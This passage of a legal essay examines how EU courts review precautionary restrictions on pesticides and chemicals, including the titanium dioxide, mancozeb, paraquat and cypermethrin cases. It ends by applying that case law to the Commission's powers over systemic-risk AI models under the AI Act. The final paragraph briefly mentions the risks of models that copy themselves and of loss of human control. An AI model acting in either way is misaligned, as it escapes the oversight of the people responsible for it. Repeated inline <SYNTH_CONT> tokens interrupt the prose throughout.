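Some precautionary measures have lasted a long time or become stricter. After the Council's interim ban on four feed antibiotics, the EU banned all antibiotics as growth promoters from 2006. When the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids in 2013, it promised to begin reviewing new scientific information within two years. In 2018 it tightened the restrictions on all three. In 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal against the 2013 restrictions, noting that the company had not challenged the 2018 rules on its two products.

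Authorities do not have to wait for research to finish before adopting a measure. Bayer argued that the Commission should have given it time to fill the data gaps that EFSA had identified, which would have taken at least one or two years after the new testing guidance was ready. The Court of Justice held that a company's right to be heard does not include a right to carry out new studies first. Once the Commission had solid evidence that raised reasonable doubt about a pesticide, the company had to show that it still met the conditions for approval. This burden of proof came from the pesticide legislation, so it does not automatically apply to other products.

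In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow*, a 2006 case about slaughtering cattle that might have been exposed to BSE, the Court of Justice said that the EU institutions must revise their rules if new information changes their view of a risk or shows that milder measures can contain it. The General Court has also held that authorities may not require proof of zero risk before relaxing a measure.

The MMT law came close to requiring such proof. Its preamble allowed higher limits only if someone could demonstrate that higher doses caused no adverse effects. The operative text required only that a risk assessment justify the increase, but the limits would stay the same if the assessment was inconclusive.

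The Commission approved fenarimol, the fungicide in Gowan, for 18 months. The company Gowan argued that this was disproportionate. The Court of Justice disagreed, because concerns about the substance's effects on hormones were unresolved and the company could apply for renewal. The Court thus accepted a very short approval as a compromise between refusing the product and approving it for the usual period of up to ten years. But the company had little time under it to produce new evidence. The approval ran out in June 2008, two and a half years before the Court ruled.

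These designs have different results if scientists learn nothing new. The fenarimol approval lapsed unless the authority renewed it, while the MMT limits stayed in force but allowed some sales to continue. An authority could also impose a restriction that expires on a fixed date unless the authority adopts a new decision, so that it would have to justify its caution again. EU judges have not generally required this, even though it would make a measure's provisional status matter much more to the companies affected.

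Reviews are especially difficult for rare catastrophes, because the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99% if the yearly risk is one in 1,000 and almost 100% if it is one in a million, so ten years without one are little help in judging which estimate is right. A useful review would have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of the safeguards. An authority could reasonably keep a restriction while researchers gather that evidence, but its case weakens if nobody is trying to reduce the uncertainty.

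### The freedom to conduct a business

Companies can also rely on Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve a general interest recognised by the EU or protect the rights of others.

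The Charter of Fundamental Rights has added little to the ordinary proportionality test in health and environmental cases. Bayer argued that its approvals had given it rights which the Commission could withdraw only under a stricter standard. The General Court replied that the pesticide law already contained adequate guarantees, including the need for new scientific knowledge and the company's right to comment. The court had little left to decide under the Charter once it had found the restrictions proportionate. It also found that they left the essence of Bayer's business freedom intact, since the company could still make pesticides, sell the insecticides for some uses and export them. A measure that closed a company down would be a harder case, though a company with other products would struggle to argue that a measure had that effect.

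Article 16 plays a modest role partly because of its wording. It recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", and in *Sky Österreich*, a 2013 case about television rights, the Court of Justice inferred from this that public authorities may limit the freedom in a broad range of ways.

The freedom to conduct a business has carried more weight when the competing interest was not health. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian music rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for illegal file-sharing, indefinitely and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that such an order would seriously infringe this freedom, because the provider would have to run a complicated, costly and permanent computer system. The order would also have threatened customers' privacy and their freedom to receive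 and share information. A company resisting a precautionary measure could cite the case, but it would have to explain why judges should give its costs similar weight against protecting people from serious harm.

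## How closely the courts check the regulator's science

A company that cannot persuade judges that a restriction is disproportionate may do better by challenging the science behind it. EU judges are lawyers and do not conduct their own scientific inquiries. They give authorities wide discretion over policy and complex science, but are stricter in enforcing the procedural duties that come with that discretion.

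### Two deferential standards

Judges review policy choices under the Fedesa standard, annulling a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. They review complex scientific findings for a manifest error of assessment. One measure can involve both. When the Commission restricted neonicotinoids, it made a scientific finding that some uses endangered bees and a policy choice to bar amateur gardeners from using the products at all.

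To prove a manifest error, a challenger normally needs enough evidence to make the authority's finding implausible. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it covers everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the authority's conclusions. They can therefore examine a calculation in some detail, but they may not replace the authority's scientific assessment with their own. If competent experts could reasonably read a study in two ways, the authority may choose either reading.

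In *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, Krajewski argues that the debate about judicial review should extend beyond these formulas to the institutions themselves, including how likely judges are to form an independent opinion on specialist questions. Procedure matters so much in these cases partly because a judge without scientific training can usually see whether an expert report discusses a factor, but may struggle to tell whether it does so well.

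### The Munich microscope

The leading judgment on procedure concerned import duty. The Technical University of Munich had imported a Japanese scanning electron microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology. German customs first admitted it duty-free, then demanded DM 31,110 in duty plus tax. Scientific instruments were exempt only if nobody in the European Community made one of equivalent scientific value, and in 1983 the Commission decided that a Philips model was equivalent. Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that EU judges could properly review such a decision by looking only for manifest errors and misuse of power.

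In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the Commission needed discretion to make complex technical evaluations. But it held that this discretion made procedural rights "of even more fundamental importance", because without them a court could not verify the facts and legal grounds for a decision. The authority must examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned present their views, and give adequate reasons.

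The Commission had met none of the requirements. It always followed the opinions of a group of experts because it had no other information about the instruments, yet there was no evidence that these experts knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did. The university knew best what its research required, but had no opportunity to address the group or comment on the group's material. The decision repeated the wording of an earlier one and did not give enough scientific reasons for treating the Philips microscope as equivalent. The Court declared the decision invalid without comparing the two instruments.

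In Pfizer, the court applied the same reasoning to precautionary measures, so it required a thorough scientific assessment before the Council could depart from SCAN's advice.

### Legislation and individual decisions

The legislature has more freedom than an authority that takes a decision against a particular company. When the Parliament and the Council make general rules, they must inform themselves, as they did in Afton, but the companies affected generally have no right to a hearing. The legislature can also explain the law's aims in the preamble without answering every objection. By contrast, Article 41 of the Charter gives a company the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm it. The institution must also give reasons that allow the company to understand the decision and challenge it. A Commission decision against a single AI provider would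 be an individual measure.

Many precautionary measures fall somewhere in between. The Commission adopts a regulation that applies to everyone, but bases it on an expert committee's technical conclusion about one substance. Judges may examine the committee's reasoning closely because the measure depends on it. The Commission's regulation classifying titanium dioxide was an example.

### The study behind the titanium dioxide classification

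Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, paper, cosmetics, medicines and toys. In 2016 France's health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) recommended a lower category, suspected carcinogen, by consensus in 2017. The Commission adopted that recommendation in a regulation dated October 2019. The classification covered powder in which at least 1% of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across.

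This kind of classification identifies a hazard without estimating how likely anyone is to inhale a harmful amount, but it still brings labelling duties and can lead to further restrictions. Manufacturers, importers and users of titanium dioxide sued the Commission, backed by chemical and paint industry associations. *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2022) lists five member states, ECHA, the Parliament and the Council among the Commission's supporters.

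The committee had relied mainly on the Heinrich study, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling titanium dioxide. Such a result is reliable only if the experiment did not overwhelm the animals' lungs. Scavenger cells normally clear away inhaled dust, but too much of it stops them from working properly. The lungs then become inflamed, and tumours may follow even if the dust is not especially toxic. The committee used the Morrow calculation to estimate how far the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs, and concluded that the overload was acceptable.

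The calculation depends on the volume of the dust, which is its mass divided by its density. The committee used the density of individual titanium dioxide particles, but the nano-sized particles in the study tend to form clumps, which are less dense. Suppose a rat's lungs contain 40 milligrams of dust. At a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, the dust occupies 10 cubic millimetres. If the clumps are half as dense, it occupies 20 cubic millimetres. An overload that seemed acceptable may then be too high for the study to be reliable.

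The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It found that the committee had not accounted for the clumping and its effect on density, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). The court therefore considered the committee's conclusion about lung overload "implausible" and held that the Commission had made the same manifest error by following it.

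The General Court's second ground was that the legislation covers only substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, which the court took to mean a property that a substance has "in and of itself". Titanium dioxide posed a danger only as particles of a certain size and form, when inhaled in quantities that overloaded the lungs. The committee itself had said this was not intrinsic toxicity in the classical sense.

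### Advocate General Ćapeta's contrary opinion

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to set the ruling aside and send the case back to the General Court to decide the companies' remaining arguments. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, quote her view that the Commission is the final interpreter of the data under the legislation when the science is uncertain. In her reading, the committee had known about the clumping and still chosen the standard density, and the General Court had annulled the classification only because it "disagreed with how the administration had assessed those factors".

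*Titanium Dioxide*, an analysis from the law firm Fieldfisher (Kila, 2025), reports that Ćapeta conceded the committee had not clearly explained its choice. But she thought that an insufficient explanation did not prove the committee had overlooked a relevant fact. She would still have let judges annul a classification based on a "scientifically impossible" choice. Kila objects that a company would find it extremely hard to prove scientific impossibility, and that Ćapeta never really explained why she thought the committee had considered everything relevant.

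Ćapeta was more convincing on intrinsic properties, which she thought should include hazards arising from a substance's form, physical state or use. If harm occurs only at high doses, the risk may be low, but the substance can still be hazardous. The General Court had a better argument when it observed that other poorly soluble dusts have the same effect, which suggests that particle size is the cause, whatever the particles are made of.

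### Why the annulment survived

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had gone too far, but it upheld the annulment. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. But it was entitled to find that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account.

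Advocate General Ćapeta accepted that the committee had considered the clumping because the committee knew about it. The Court disagreed and required evidence that the committee had taken the clumping into account when choosing the density. It found that the opinion "contained nothing" of the kind (paragraph 121, as Kila quotes it). Scientific uncertainty about the clumping did not excuse the committee from taking it into account (paragraph 123). So although the precautionary principle allows an authority to act without proof, the authority still cannot ignore a relevant factor it knows about.

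The Court also rejected Ćapeta's argument that judges should not call one study "decisive" when the legislation requires the committee to weigh all the evidence together. The committee could give some evidence more weight than other evidence, and the judges could recognise that it had done so. If the Court had accepted her argument, the Commission could have answered a serious flaw in its main study by pointing to weaker studies that would not have justified the classification on their own.

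The Court did not rule on the meaning of "intrinsic property", because the General Court had included that ground only for completeness. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirmed in December that the EU-wide classification no longer applied.

### Whether the Court reviewed the science

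The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux thinks the Court of Justice avoided a genuine review for manifest error by relying on an unconvincing distinction between faulting a committee for ignoring a factor and saying what the committee should have concluded. Before faulting the committee, a judge must decide that the factor is relevant, which requires some scientific judgment. The Court could criticise the committee for neglecting the clumping only because it accepted that clumping might affect the calculation.

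Bailleux also argues that the Court misdescribed the lower court's ruling. In his view, the General Court had said only that the committee could not presume that the standard value applied, and had not chosen a density. He thinks judges should openly correct errors that defy logic or depart from mainstream scientific opinion, and leave genuine controversies to the experts.

The industry was much happier with the judgment. Mayer Brown (2025), which represented the titanium dioxide producers, said it confirmed that "factual complexity is not a barrier for judicial review". In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch called the judgment contradictory and feared that it would encourage more industry challenges.

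The judgment supports the industry's main point, but only in a fairly narrow form. The judges examined a technical calculation and annulled the classification because of a gap in it. Altius' *Titanium dioxide* (2025), another law firm's analysis, correctly says that judges may identify an error but may not determine the correct technical result. The American Chemistry Council's *Titanium Dioxide Ruling Emphasizes Scientific Evidence as Basis for Regulation* goes too far when it says that the science did not support the classification, since the Court did not decide whether inhaling titanium dioxide can cause cancer. Mayer Brown's statement that the General Court's reading of "intrinsic property" remains fully in effect also needs qualifying, because the Court of Justice never endorsed that reading.

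Bailleux is right that the distinction is thin, but he and the industry disagree less than it seems. He too wanted the judges to examine the committee's reasoning, and objected mainly to how the Court of Justice described its own review. The distinction could still matter if the committee reconsiders titanium dioxide. Under the Court's reasoning, the committee can still choose a density, provided it addresses the clumping. It would have had less choice if the General Court had been allowed to settle the value. The Court did not comment on Ćapeta's "scientifically impossible" test, so it remains unclear how closely judges would examine a committee's explanation for keeping the standard density.

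### An error that did not save mancozeb

Three months later, a different challenge failed even though the judges found a manifest error. Mancozeb is a fungicide used on crops such as potatoes and vines. In December 2020 the Commission refused to renew its approval because it was toxic for reproduction, it disrupted hormones, and people could be exposed to more of it than the safety limits allowed, for example by working with it or living near treated fields. Two companies that sold it, UPL and Indofil, sued. They lost in 2023, but in 2024 the Court of Justice sent one part of the case back because the General Court had not fully examined it.

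The problem was the Commission's first reason, that mancozeb was classified as toxic for reproduction in category 1B, for presumed effects in humans. Officially it was still in category 2, for suspected effects. ECHA's committee had proposed the stricter category, but its opinion was not binding. The Court of Justice had held that the Commission could use the opinion as scientific evidence if it represented the latest knowledge, but that the opinion alone could not override the official classification unless the Commission properly explained why.

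In *UPL Europe Ltd and Indofil Industries (Netherlands) BV v European Commission* (29 October 2025), the General Court of the European Union looked for evidence beyond the committee's opinion and found none. The Commission cited a Polish assessment, but that assessment essentially summarised the opinion and agreed with it. The Commission also noted that it had officially moved mancozeb to category 1B less than three months after refusing renewal. The judges replied that they had to assess the refusal on the facts and law at the time, and that the new classification was based solely on the same opinion. The Commission had therefore made a manifest error, even though it had correctly predicted the classification.

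The refusal still stood because the companies had not shown a manifest error in the other two reasons. Those reasons were enough together because the pesticide legislation normally bars approval of a substance that disrupts human hormones unless people's exposure to it is negligible. The companies argued that assessors had focused too much on ethylene thiourea, a substance that forms when mancozeb breaks down, and that Greece had found a way to use mancozeb safely on cereals. The General Court dismissed the action. It held that the companies had raised these arguments too late and said it would have rejected them anyway, because breakdown products can be relevant to approval and the earlier judgments had already dealt with the Greek assessment.

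A company contesting a refusal to renew an approval must therefore challenge every reason that could justify the refusal in its original application to the court. One clear error is not enough to overturn the decision if the remaining reasons support it. Even a successful challenge would not normally return the product to the market permanently, because the Commission would still have to decide whether it met the conditions for approval.

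### Gaps in the file

Regulators and their lawyers might conclude that the courts strike down measures more often because of a gap in the file than because the authority chose too high a level of safety. The courts struck down the titanium dioxide classification, the microscope decision and the restrictions on fipronil because of such gaps. In Fedesa, Pfizer and Afton, companies complained that the measures were too strict, and lost.

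But the microscope, titanium dioxide and mancozeb cases do not really test the second half of that claim. The microscope dispute had nothing to do with safety. The titanium dioxide regulation identified a hazard without deciding how much risk was acceptable, and the mancozeb case depended on criteria the legislature had already set. None of the challengers could have won by showing that the Commission had chosen too high a level of protection.

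The courts do not always annul a measure when they find a gap in the science behind it. The classification of titanium dioxide depended entirely on one study, which a flawed calculation undermined, whereas the refusal to renew mancozeb's approval had other reasons to support it. A measure is therefore more likely to survive review if it has several independent grounds, each with its own evidence, than if it relies on several reports that all repeat the same opinion.

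Better record-keeping will not answer every objection a court raises. The General Court's second objection to the titanium dioxide classification concerned the meaning of the legislation, so no additional data would have answered it. Even the density problem may need more than a fuller explanation. If the committee repeated its calculation with a lower density and found that the rats' lungs had been too heavily overloaded, it could no longer rely on its main study and would need other evidence that titanium dioxide causes cancer.

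## When the law requires more precaution

In most of the cases so far, companies complained that a measure was too strict. Governments and environmental groups sometimes complain instead that an authority approved a dangerous product or relaxed its rules too soon. They have to show that the authority had a duty to do more, which is difficult when the usual rule only permits institutions to take protective measures.

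EU judges have occasionally described precaution as a duty, and *Fact or Fiction?* (Paulini, 2020) gives two examples. In Pfizer, the Court of First Instance said that an authority "can be required to act" before any harm has appeared. In a later case brought by France, the same court said that an institution must adopt provisional measures when a risk exceeds the level society finds acceptable. The institution normally decides what that level is, so this second duty doesn't cover risks it has chosen to tolerate. A challenger therefore has a much stronger case when legislation has already set the level.

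### Paraquat and the sheep flocks

In 2003 the Commission added paraquat, a weedkiller, to the list of substances that member states could authorise in pesticides. Sweden sued, arguing that paraquat endangered birds, hares and the workers who sprayed it. The Commission replied that field studies showed no significant danger to workers who followed the recommended practice, and that suitable restrictions would make the risk to animals acceptable.

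The pesticides directive contained numerical limits for both risks. Member states could not authorise a product if workers' exposure under the proposed conditions of use exceeded the acceptable operator exposure level. For animals, they had to refuse authorisation if the dose at which long-term harm begins was less than five times the dose the animals would receive, unless a proper risk assessment showed that the impact would be acceptable.

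The Court of First Instance annulled the approval in July 2007. It read the directive together with the precautionary principle and held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety is in principle enough to refuse approval, even if it does not resolve the scientific uncertainty. Before approving a substance subject to restrictions, the Commission had to establish "beyond a reasonable doubt" that its use under those restrictions would meet the directive's safety requirements. Studies from Guatemala and France had found workers exposed to more than the permitted level, and the Commission's evidence on animals was insufficient to justify an exception. The court also found that the Commission's file contained no assessment of the research on a possible link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease.

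France's case concerned the family of brain diseases that includes BSE and scrapie. EU rules from 2003 required the authorities to slaughter the whole flock, apart from genetically resistant animals, when a sheep or goat had such a disease. In 2007 the Commission relaxed the rules for flocks in which further tests had ruled out BSE. Member states could spare the flock or allow people to eat the animals, provided those over 18 months old passed a rapid test.

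The French food safety agency objected that the further tests could not reliably rule out BSE and that other diseases in the family might also pass to humans. EFSA, its EU counterpart, found no evidence that scrapie infects people but could not rule it out. In an interim order, *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), a judge of the Court of First Instance found these doubts serious enough to suspend the relaxed rules until the court had decided the case. The Commission adopted similar rules in 2008, and France challenged those too.

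France lost its case for annulment in the General Court in 2011 and again on appeal in 2013, although the same doubts had justified a suspension in 2007. The General Court examined the science at length, repeatedly described the risk as low, very low or extremely low, and held that the Commission had not made a manifest error in relaxing the rules.

### Why Sweden won and France lost

The legal scholar Leonelli attributes the different results mainly to the amount of risk and uncertainty. In Leonelli's view, the courts use a *quantitative threshold*, finding a breach of the precautionary principle only when both are very high. Paraquat could seriously injure people and kill animals, and the experts disagreed on whether the safeguards would work, whereas the remaining risk from sheep and goats was small.

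This explanation is part of a broader argument about why EU authorities have discretion. Leonelli contrasts the EU with an ideal system in which experts regulate only proven dangers and weigh costs against benefits. Such a system would hardly need politicians to manage risks. EU politicians have broad discretion because they must decide whether uncertain risks are worth running, so Leonelli concludes that precaution is a limit built into that discretion. When a challenger wants more protection, judges should therefore ask whether the authority complied with the precautionary principle, not just whether it made a manifest error.

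The courts focus on the amount of risk and avoid the question Leonelli considers central to precaution, whether society should accept the risk at all. A community might reasonably refuse a small risk of irreversible harm from a product it does not need, but a court that looks only for high risks would not help it. Leonelli nevertheless thinks the courts are right to hold back. If judges decided which risks are socially acceptable, challengers could attack almost any measure short of a ban, because some uncertainty always remains.

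A simpler explanation for the two results is that Sweden could rely on limits in the directive and France had nothing similar. The court could annul the paraquat approval without deciding how much exposure was too much, because the legislature had already decided that. In the French case, it would have had to replace the Commission's view of acceptable risk with its own. Leonelli thinks the paraquat approval would probably have failed even if exposure had been within the limit. The judgment gives little support for this, since the judges compared the evidence with the directive's requirements at each step. But the risk was also much higher in the paraquat case, so these two cases alone can't show which explanation is better.

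### Whether legislation can be too lax

Another case raised the possibility that the legislation itself breaches the precautionary principle. In Ariège, in south-western France, activists including a man named Blaise damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in a shop. At their criminal trial, they said they had wanted to warn the public, and they relied on necessity and the precautionary principle in their defence. The prosecution agreed that the validity of the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation could affect the charges, so the criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether four features of the regulation were compatible with the precautionary principle.

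The Foix court was concerned that the regulation did not define "active substance" precisely and might neglect the combined effects of a product's ingredients. It was also concerned that companies supplied the safety studies on their own products, and that the regulation seemed to exempt finished products from tests for cancer and other long-term harm.

In October 2019 the Court of Justice held that the EU legislature must comply with the precautionary principle when it makes rules for selling pesticides. The rules must give the authorities enough information to assess health risks properly, not merely mention the principle. But the Court looked only for a manifest error by the legislature and found nothing that affected the pesticide regulation's validity.

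It reached this result partly by reading the regulation strictly. The applicant has to prove that its product is safe, and the authorities may not presume that it is. The applicant may supply the studies, but the authorities must assess them independently and objectively. They must also consider other reliable evidence and may not automatically give the applicant's studies the most weight. They must consider known interactions between ingredients. They may not authorise a product that causes cancer or other long-term harm, and summary tests are not enough to exclude that danger.

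Paulini criticises the Court for testing only whether the regulation was generally adequate, without applying its own standard to each of the four features. The Court also ignored evidence that the rules were not working well in practice, although the defendants had cited a European Parliament committee that wanted both the regulation and its implementation improved. Leonelli agrees that the real problems lay in implementation, but thinks a challenge to the legislation could never have solved them. Both are right about the limits of the 2019 judgment, but challengers later used the Court's strict reading of the regulation against the Commission.

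### Current science and overdue reviews

Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), an environmental organisation, has brought most of the recent cases. One, decided in April 2024, challenged the Dutch authorisation of Closer, an insecticide that another member state had assessed. The Court of Justice held that the Netherlands could depart from that assessment if it had more reliable data showing an unacceptable risk. Challengers can also rely on the most reliable data available when they contest an authorisation in a national court. In a related judgment that day, the Court held that national authorities examining a pesticide must consider the harm it might do by disrupting hormones, using the scientific knowledge available at the time of the examination, even if the EU approved its active substance under older criteria.

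Another group of cases concerned pesticides whose approvals ran out before anyone had finished reassessing them. The regulation allows the Commission to extend an approval if the delay is not the applicant's fault. According to PAN Europe's press release *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission to extend*, the Commission granted 136 extensions in 2021, covering about 30% of approved substances, and some reassessments were up to ten years late. The organisation blames companies for submitting incomplete applications and member states for hiring too few assessors.

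The General Court of the European Union ruled against the Commission on 19 November 2025 in a case about dimoxystrobin, a fungicide identified in the official notice *Judgment of the General Court of 19 November 2025* (2025). PAN Europe says that the fungicide's approval had been extended by six years in all, and that the court allowed extensions only as an exceptional and temporary measure. The Commission must work out how much time each assessment still needs and may not grant extensions automatically. The court decided two similar cases on the same day, one about the fungicide boscalid and the other about glyphosate. The pesticide maker Bayer had supported the Commission in the glyphosate case, *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025).

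These judgments treat delay differently from the cases about restrictions. A provisional restriction may last as long as the science remains inadequate and the risk too high. But a provisional extension of an approval keeps a product on sale without a new assessment, so an authority that waits for better evidence may defeat the purpose of the review. The difference comes from the pesticide regulation, under which approvals expire and companies must prove again that their products are safe.

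### Cypermethrin

The most detailed judgment so far concerns cypermethrin, an insecticide. In 2018 EFSA identified four "critical areas of concern", a term it uses when it cannot conclude that even one typical use of a substance would be safe, or when the substance is unlikely to meet the approval criteria. According to ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, three were high risks to aquatic life, to honeybees, and to other insects and related animals outside the treated fields. The fourth was that EFSA could not tell whether the batches tested in the safety studies matched the product that companies wanted to sell.

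The Commission renewed the approval in November 2021 with restrictions. PAN Europe asked it to reconsider, and sued when it refused. The General Court dismissed the case in February 2024. It held that the Commission could reduce the risks to an acceptable level by imposing mitigation measures, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Plant protection products* (2024). The legal scholar de Sadeleer (2024), in *Renewal of an active substance found in an insecticide*, thought that the General Court had applied the precautionary principle too formally.

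PAN Europe won most of its appeal on 18 December 2025. The judgment, published in French as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (quatrième chambre)* (2025), requires the Commission to consider both EFSA's conclusions and the report of the member state that first assessed the substance. The Commission has broad discretion when the two disagree. But if the risk assessment identifies a critical area of concern, the Commission would normally breach the precautionary principle by departing from that assessment. It may depart from it only by showing that mitigation measures will allow the substance to meet the approval criteria (paragraph 102).

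The measures also have to work in practice. The Commission had required farmers to limit the spray drifting beyond their fields, to protect insects there. EFSA had found a high risk even if farmers prevented 95% of the drift, the most the official guidance assumed they could achieve. For some cereal and rapeseed crops, they would need to prevent 99.3%, which in theory meant leaving a 150-metre strip unsprayed. For potatoes, even a 250-metre strip and a 99.6% reduction were not enough. EFSA had warned that reductions above 95% were "challenging in practice" because of wind and uneven ground.

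The Commission said that national experts at a committee meeting had identified a safe use. Only Germany had called the measures unrealistic, so the Commission argued that the other states must have thought the measures would work. The Court rejected this inference. It also held that the Commission could not leave the question to member states when they later authorised individual products, because the regulation requires at least one use to be safe in realistic conditions before the EU approves the substance.

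The tested batches contained new impurities, and EFSA could not rule out that some of them damaged genes. The Commission claimed that EFSA had since "confirmed" that only one impurity, hexane, mattered, but could not point to any document in which EFSA had done so. The Commission had also raised the minimum purity of cypermethrin from 900 to 920 grams per kilogram, without explaining how this addressed EFSA's concern about the other impurities.

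The Commission also had not established that a product containing cypermethrin was safe in the long term. It had safety data sheets for each ingredient, but these could not show how the ingredients interacted. It relied on the absence of concerns about long-term harm from EFSA and the assessing member state, although neither had expressly examined it. The Court cited the 2019 glyphosate judgment and repeated that the authorities may not presume a product is safe. In the neonicotinoid case, the General Court had let the Commission infer from governments' silence that a ban was doing no significant environmental damage. In the cypermethrin case, the Commission was approving a pesticide, and the legislation required proof that it was safe.

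The Court rejected some of PAN Europe's arguments. PAN Europe argued that the Commission should have refused renewal because EFSA lacked the data to decide whether cypermethrin disrupts human hormones. The Court replied that the approval criteria depend on whether the available evidence shows such an effect, so gaps in the data do not automatically prevent approval. It said the same about 24 other gaps, which EFSA had not treated as critical. The precautionary principle does not remove all the Commission's discretion whenever data are missing (paragraph 207). However, the Commission could not postpone the requirement to show how toxic each of cypermethrin's eight molecular forms was, because the legislation required that information in the original application.

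### What the 2025 judgments mean for Leonelli's argument

Leonelli's quantitative threshold explains only part of the cypermethrin judgment. It fits the ruling on spray drift, which concerned a high risk and a numerical limit. For the impurities and the finished product, the regulation required someone to establish safety, and the Court found that nobody had. That was enough for the Court, which did not find that either was very dangerous. Leonelli's account fits the extension cases even less well, because the judges could decide them without estimating the danger from any of the three pesticides.

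The better explanation is that courts demand more precaution when legislation tells the authority what it must establish. The legislation may set a numerical limit, as for paraquat, or require proof of safety, as for cypermethrin. This explanation also accounts for why France lost, and why PAN Europe failed on hormone disruption even though important data were missing. A challenger should therefore start with the wording of the legislation and use the precautionary principle to support a strict reading of it.

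Leonelli's deeper criticism still holds. The judges in these cases enforced choices that the legislature had already made. They did not ask whether farmers needed the pesticide enough to justify the uncertainty, or whether society would rather accept lower harvests. Where the legislature has told an authority only to keep risks acceptable, a group that wants more protection is still in much the same position as France.

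### Who can demand more protection

Member states, the European Parliament and the Council can challenge an EU measure as too weak without showing a particular interest. Environmental groups mostly use internal review under the EU's Aarhus Regulation, which lets them ask an EU institution to reconsider a decision it has taken under environmental law. If the institution refuses, they can challenge the refusal in the General Court.

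To qualify, a group must be an independent non-profit organisation that has existed for more than two years and has environmental protection as its main aim. It must also present facts or legal arguments that raise "plausible doubts" about the decision. In the cypermethrin case, the General Court rejected PAN Europe's doubts about long-term safety partly because a confidential file might contain the missing assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that this was wrong because PAN Europe could not see the file and the General Court had not asked for it.

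Until 2021 the procedure covered only decisions about individual cases, which excluded most pesticide approvals. A reform that year extended it to general rules that are not legislation. In its press release *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved by the European*, PAN Europe credits the reform with making the cypermethrin case possible. Since 2023, members of the public have also been able to request a review if the decision directly harms their rights more than other people's, or if at least 4,000 people from five member states support the request.

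A successful challenge does not necessarily take the product off the market. The Court annulled parts of the Commission's refusal to reconsider cypermethrin, but not the approval itself. The headline of PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* therefore overstates the result. PAN Europe complains there that the Commission responded by starting another lengthy procedure. The case had already taken almost four years from the request for review, and the approval could last at most seven.

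Internal review has no equivalent outside environmental law. A consumer or patients' group that thinks an EU measure is too weak normally has to meet the same conditions as a company. Individual concern is especially hard to show when a danger is widespread, because nobody is singled out. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too low, and the Court of Justice refused to hear the case because the legislation did not concern them individually.

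Such a group could instead start a case in a national court and hope that the judge refers it to Luxembourg, as the court in Foix did. But it would need a national decision or dispute on which to base the case, and there may be none if the Commission supervises companies directly. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows actions against institutions that unlawfully fail to act, but a private group can use it only if the institution has failed to address a binding act to that group. Even a member state would have to show that the institution had a duty to act, which would be difficult where the Commission has discretion, as it does in enforcing the AI Act.

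An environmental group might argue that the Aarhus Regulation covers a decision made under the AI Act. The regulation defines environmental law by its objectives, and environmental protection is one of the AI Act's stated aims. In 2018 the General Court read that definition broadly enough to include health risks from genetically modified soybeans. No EU court has decided whether the definition could include the AI Act, and the argument would be much weaker for a danger such as a cyberattack than for one that reaches people through the environment.

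## What the AI Act allows the Commission to demand

In the pesticide cases, the result depended largely on what the legislation required the authority to establish. The AI Act likewise sets its own condition for each demand the Commission can make of an AI provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but did not change the definitions of risk or the Commission's powers over the most capable models.

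### Which risks and which models the act covers

The act's duties for the most capable models concern *systemic risk*. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition, which has three parts. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to society in general. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

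An effect may be reasonably foreseeable even if it is very unlikely. Someone who buys a house on a flood plain can foresee a flood even if the chance in any one year is only one in 200. On this reading, foreseeability depends on whether there are good grounds for thinking the effect could happen, which is close to the test in Pfizer. A provider might argue that the word "reasonably" excludes very unlikely effects. It may exclude some remote ones, and no EU court has yet interpreted it here. Recital 110 in the act's preamble helps the Commission because it mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and problems of human control. A provider would struggle to argue that nobody foresaw these dangers when the legislature had listed them, though the list does not show that any particular model poses them.

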